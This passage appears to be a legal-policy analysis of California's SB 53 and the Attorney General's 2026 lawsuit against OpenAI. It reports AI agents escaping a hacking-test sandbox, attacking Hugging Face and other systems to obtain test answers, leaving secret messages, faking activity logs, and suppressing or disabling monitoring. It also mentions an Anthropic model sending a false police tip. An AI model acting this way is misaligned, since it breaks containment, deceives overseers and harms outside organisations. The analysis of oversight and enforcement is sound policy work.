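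- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
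- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith

Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish a shorter report with each model.

The state sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. But while a commitment remains in the framework, breaking it violates state law. Before 2026, the attorney general's office would have had to argue that a broken safety promise had deceived the public.

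Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. An injunction could matter more than the fine to a company like OpenAI. SB 53 preserves the state's other legal remedies, so the office could probably seek one under the UCL.

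The office has to learn of a violation before it can bring any of these cases. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who go to the Attorney General and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group and removed protection for contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a hidden danger is protected only by the state's general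 whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and may not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then made the first public accusation under SB 53, based on its reading of OpenAI's documents. It said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place before the release.

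*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

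Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI's good faith might excuse a misleading statement about its compliance, but SB 53 has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A judge would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. If a developer can settle that question itself, in a document it publishes on release day, the duty to follow the framework barely constrains it. The case would be a good test of the law, even though nobody alleges that the model caused a catastrophe. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

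### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

| Category | Harm required | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their theft or alteration | Death or bodily injury | No known injury, and the target was another company's servers |
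| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | In effect, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The right kind of event, but no sign of harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None | Arguable |

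So an intrusion that injures nobody counts only if it does enormous damage or involves this kind of deception. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The fourth category makes that conclusion less certain. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth category, and a test designed to elicit hacking is not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. In late August, after Snow had testified, the independent evaluators at METR published findings that agents had left one another secret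 messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and that this does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could also cite OES's position, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for not filing a report that the responsible agency said it didn't need. The office would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which must cover the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. That claim would not require an injury or a reportable incident.

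The gap in the reporting rules is partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and to maintain a way to shut down their models.

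### Enforcement so far

There is little public sign that the office has enforced SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". When Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, he relied on public nuisance and the UCL. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that his office alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

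Two policy institutes have nonetheless defended the law's basic approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and argues that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks, so that legislators neither lock in bad rules nor act too late. Companies design their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims.

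The Hugging Face attack complicates that defense, because the public learned of it through disclosures that Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to make, not through SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do say that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their argument for starting with transparency still seems right, but California has trusted AI companies much more than it has verified what they say.

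OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That concern is weaker if the new duties apply only to companies above the existing $500 million threshold.

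On November 18 Newsom went further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards written by the state, mandatory independent testing, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Most of this would need legislation. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), and an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote.

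Starting January 1, 2027, OES must publish an anonymized annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The underlying reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so these summaries may give the public its first official count of the reports that developers and their employees have made to the state.

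## The 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over its tests of experimental models, not ChatGPT or anything else the company sells. The suit appears to be the first in which a US state has used public nuisance law over what AI agents did during a developer's internal testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

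### From the attack to the complaint

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Some 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

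The known damage was modest for an attack of that size. But OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. On September 30 the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena seeking more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models five days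 before the subpoena and resumed it the day after, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

The office sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. The office says OpenAI had replied with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged "constructively" with the office.

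Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. Suing gives him the wider tools of civil litigation, including questioning OpenAI's employees under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what the company must hand over. That may be one reason he sued so soon.

### What the office alleges

According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, although it told the Attorney General's office that there had been more than 80. These counts don't show how serious the incidents were, since a brief visit to a forbidden website and a days-long attack on a company could each count as one. The office says OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to judge their severity.

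Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Missing the signs would mean the monitoring was poor, but ignoring them would be harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff would have knowingly taken a risk with other people's computers.

According to the California Attorney General, later discoveries included attacks on a foreign government's health database and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator-level access. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites two further admissions by OpenAI. In October, the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models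 become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court. It can first file a demurrer, arguing that the facts alleged, even if true, do not show that it broke the law. If a judge agreed, the case could end without a trial.

### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

The claim under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) attacks OpenAI's safety practices as well as its statements. The part about statements runs as follows:

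1. OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.
2. Those assurances were misleading. Agents escaped, OpenAI took days to find out, and the company was not following its own policies.
3. The assurances were likely to deceive the public.
4. OpenAI made them in the course of business, so the UCL applies.

A California precedent helps Bonta with the last step. In 2002 the state's supreme court allowed a UCL suit against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate. The court held that factual claims a company makes about its own operations to promote sales are commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. OpenAI's statements about its testing fit that description fairly well, although the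 company could say that it wrote its technical safety documents for researchers and policymakers.

OpenAI has a better chance of contesting whether it misled anyone. Courts distinguish factual claims from vague praise that no reasonable person would rely on. The case could depend on OpenAI's exact words, because "robust" monitoring may be too vague to be false, while a judge can check a promise of constant oversight. Headwaters Wire reports a checkable allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities.

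OpenAI could also cite its own warnings, since by Bonta's account it has been talking about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A customer who had read those warnings would know that the models were dangerous, but not that OpenAI was failing to monitor them. The warnings may even have made OpenAI's assurances more persuasive.

The office does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. It can also argue that the testing itself was an "unfair" practice, whatever OpenAI said about it. The outcome of that argument is less predictable, because a judge may not want to use the unsettled unfairness standard to write safety rules for AI laboratories.

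### Is the testing a public nuisance?

At a press conference, Bonta said that without safeguards the models "pose a danger to anything connected to the internet", as Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*. The nuisance claim turns that remark into a legal argument:

1. The public shares a right to use connected computer systems safely.
2. OpenAI's testing substantially interferes with that right, because its agents have repeatedly escaped and could do so again.
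3. The interference is unreasonable, because the danger outweighs the value of testing in this way.
4. OpenAI caused it.

Causation is the easiest part of the nuisance claim. When states sued opioid makers, the companies could say that doctors, pharmacists and patients stood between their products and the harm. Oklahoma's supreme court also objected to applying nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. Neither argument helps OpenAI much, because it had not sold these models to anyone, and its own agents attacked another company during its own tests. That is closer to what nuisance law has traditionally covered, a dangerous activity that harms the neighbors.

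It is less clear whether the public shares the right in question. The agents broke into the systems of particular organizations, so OpenAI can argue that these are private wrongs for which each victim can sue. Bonta can respond with California's 2017 lead-paint ruling, in which the appeals court found a public right even though the paint was inside private homes. The court compared housing to essential community resources such as water and electricity, and Bonta can make the same comparison for the internet. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), Bonta's office fears that agents could interfere with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions.

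So far, though, nobody has alleged that they did. In 1994 another California appeals court rejected a nuisance suit by property owners who feared that jet-fuel tanks at a nearby airport would explode, because fear of a future accident was not enough. OpenAI will probably rely on that case. But the plaintiffs there were private owners, not the state, and the tanks had not exploded, whereas OpenAI's agents have already escaped many times. California officials can also get a fire hazard removed before a fire starts. Bonta's claim is strong if the other incidents resemble the Hugging Face attack and much weaker if most were trivial, so the details OpenAI has withheld are important to both sides.

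The lead-paint ruling could also hurt Bonta because it depended on evidence that the manufacturers knew of the hazard when they promoted their paint for indoor use. OpenAI knew that its models might be dangerous, since it was testing them for dangerous abilities, but it may not have known that the test environment was faulty. Bonta alleges that it knew both, and the "ignored or missed" warning signs will matter in deciding whether it knew about the environment.

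His weakest criticism is that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits protections from the models it experiments on. A developer can't find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, and the public is safer if the developer finds out before release. The reasonable objection is that OpenAI ran such tests without adequate containment and monitoring.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said Bonta seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, according to Boone. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Xinhua lists more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring among the changes. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced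 that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills.

The claim that the problem is industry-wide is largely true. Four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the UCL. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluation group, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

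But this is a poor legal defense. Other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's statements about itself accurate, and a common practice can still be unreasonable. The argument may help Bonta, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to say that the attack was unforeseeable. The argument is stronger as one about policy, because an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to test as they like and might slow down the company now under the closest scrutiny.

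OpenAI's new safeguards matter more to the remedy than to liability. Judges are reluctant to order a company to stop something it has already stopped. Bonta can answer that OpenAI could reverse these voluntary changes whenever they became inconvenient, and that it has assured the public about its safeguards before.

Other states are also pursuing OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). At least eight states had already sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, and Florida's suit in June included a public nuisance claim, as PPC Land reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

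### Why not SB 53 or the 2025 agreement?

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the UCL and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, not SB 53 or the memorandum of understanding (MOU) from OpenAI's restructuring. The omission of SB 53 is surprising because that law requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, and the office alleges that OpenAI did not.

However, a caption doesn't limit the evidence or determine every legal argument. SB 53 could still be relevant through the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices.

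Bonta's office had good reasons not to build the case on SB 53. The state's emergency office had already testified that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI could also dispute what its framework required, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, and the UCL has no general equivalent. xAI's appeal over AB 2013 could weaken disclosure laws like SB 53 while Bonta's case is under way, whereas the UCL and nuisance law have survived decades of litigation.

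Suing under the MOU would have been harder still. The MOU mostly sets out who controls OpenAI and who must approve safety decisions, and an escape by OpenAI's agents does not by itself breach those terms. The office would need to show, for example, that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had not done its job, and to do that it would need to know what the committee heard and decided. It could learn this from evidence in this lawsuit. The office reserved its rights in the MOU, so it could bring a separate claim later.

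Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the Foundation controls. A court order against both would also bind the Foundation, which can require safety measures or stop a release.

### What Bonta is asking for

The office wants an injunction against the alleged unlawful practices and an order to abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution of money OpenAI obtained improperly, surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties. The orders could affect OpenAI far more than the penalties. A judge might require better isolation of test environments, constant monitoring or prompt reports to the state. If OpenAI then failed to comply, it would face contempt proceedings, a stronger sanction than anything in the MOU.

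A court order would have to be specific enough for OpenAI to know whether it was complying. An order to "test models safely" would be too vague, but detailed technical rules could be out of date within months. The court would probably need outside experts to help write the order and check compliance.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the sum is:

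80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so it is unlikely that Bonta chose the UCL to collect a larger fine for each incident. A $1 million fine would have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

The UCL total could be very large if the court counted people instead of incidents. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, California's supreme court counted the people the company had misled. If OpenAI misled one million Californians, and both defendants were responsible, the maximum would be $5 billion. Counting people makes sense for the claim about misleading statements, while counting incidents fits the claim about unsafe testing.

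The actual penalty would probably be well below that maximum. A judge must weigh the seriousness of the conduct, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and the defendant's wealth. In the office's case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted violations by the number of deceptive communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. An appeals court upheld about $302 million in 2022. To get a similar result, the office would need evidence of how many people saw OpenAI's assurances.

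Large penalties would also create a problem because anything the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which the Attorney General is supposed to protect. The office could seek most of the money from the business, but the Foundation would still bear some of the cost as a shareholder.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

The lawsuit concerns past tests and can't set rules for every developer. In December 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from the San Francisco Peninsula, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the computing power used for self-improving AI (models that help build more capable successors) and require verified safety reports. In his complaint against OpenAI, Bonta cites the AI field's push toward self-improvement as one reason that safeguards and oversight are essential.

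A limit on computing power has practical advantages over the standards in the lawsuit. The state can measure computing power, at least roughly, and SB 53 already uses it to decide which developers the law covers. A limit would also apply before anything went wrong, whereas Bonta had to wait until OpenAI's agents had attacked someone. It would cover OpenAI's competitors too, which would address the company's complaint about being singled out.

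Such a law would have serious drawbacks. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a fixed limit would steadily loosen in practice as better methods let developers do more with the same amount. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so the law would need to distinguish clearly between that work and self-improvement. Too broad a definition would cover ordinary programming tools, and companies would get around a narrow one by relabeling their projects. They could also move the work to another state or country. California might try to cover models trained elsewhere but offered to Californians, though that would invite a constitutional challenge. Congress could also override the whole law.

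Verified reports would address a weakness in SB 53, which relies heavily on what developers say about themselves. Their value depends on who verifies them, because an evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news, while a state agency would need staff who are hard to hire on a government salary. The reports could also face the First Amendment objection that xAI has raised against AB 2013. The limit on computing power is less vulnerable to that objection because it restricts what companies do rather than requiring them to disclose information.

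Enforcing a limit on computing power would raise a similar staffing problem. The Attorney General's office is the natural choice to enforce it, since only that office can seek penalties under SB 53. But it would need data center records, and engineers who can interpret them, while a training run was still under way. An investigation that took as long as the one into the Hugging Face attack could easily end after the model had been trained.

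If the Legislature passes the bill as ordinary legislation in 2027, it would take effect in January 2028. Until then, any limits on how OpenAI tests its models would have to come from the company, federal action, or the judge in San Francisco.
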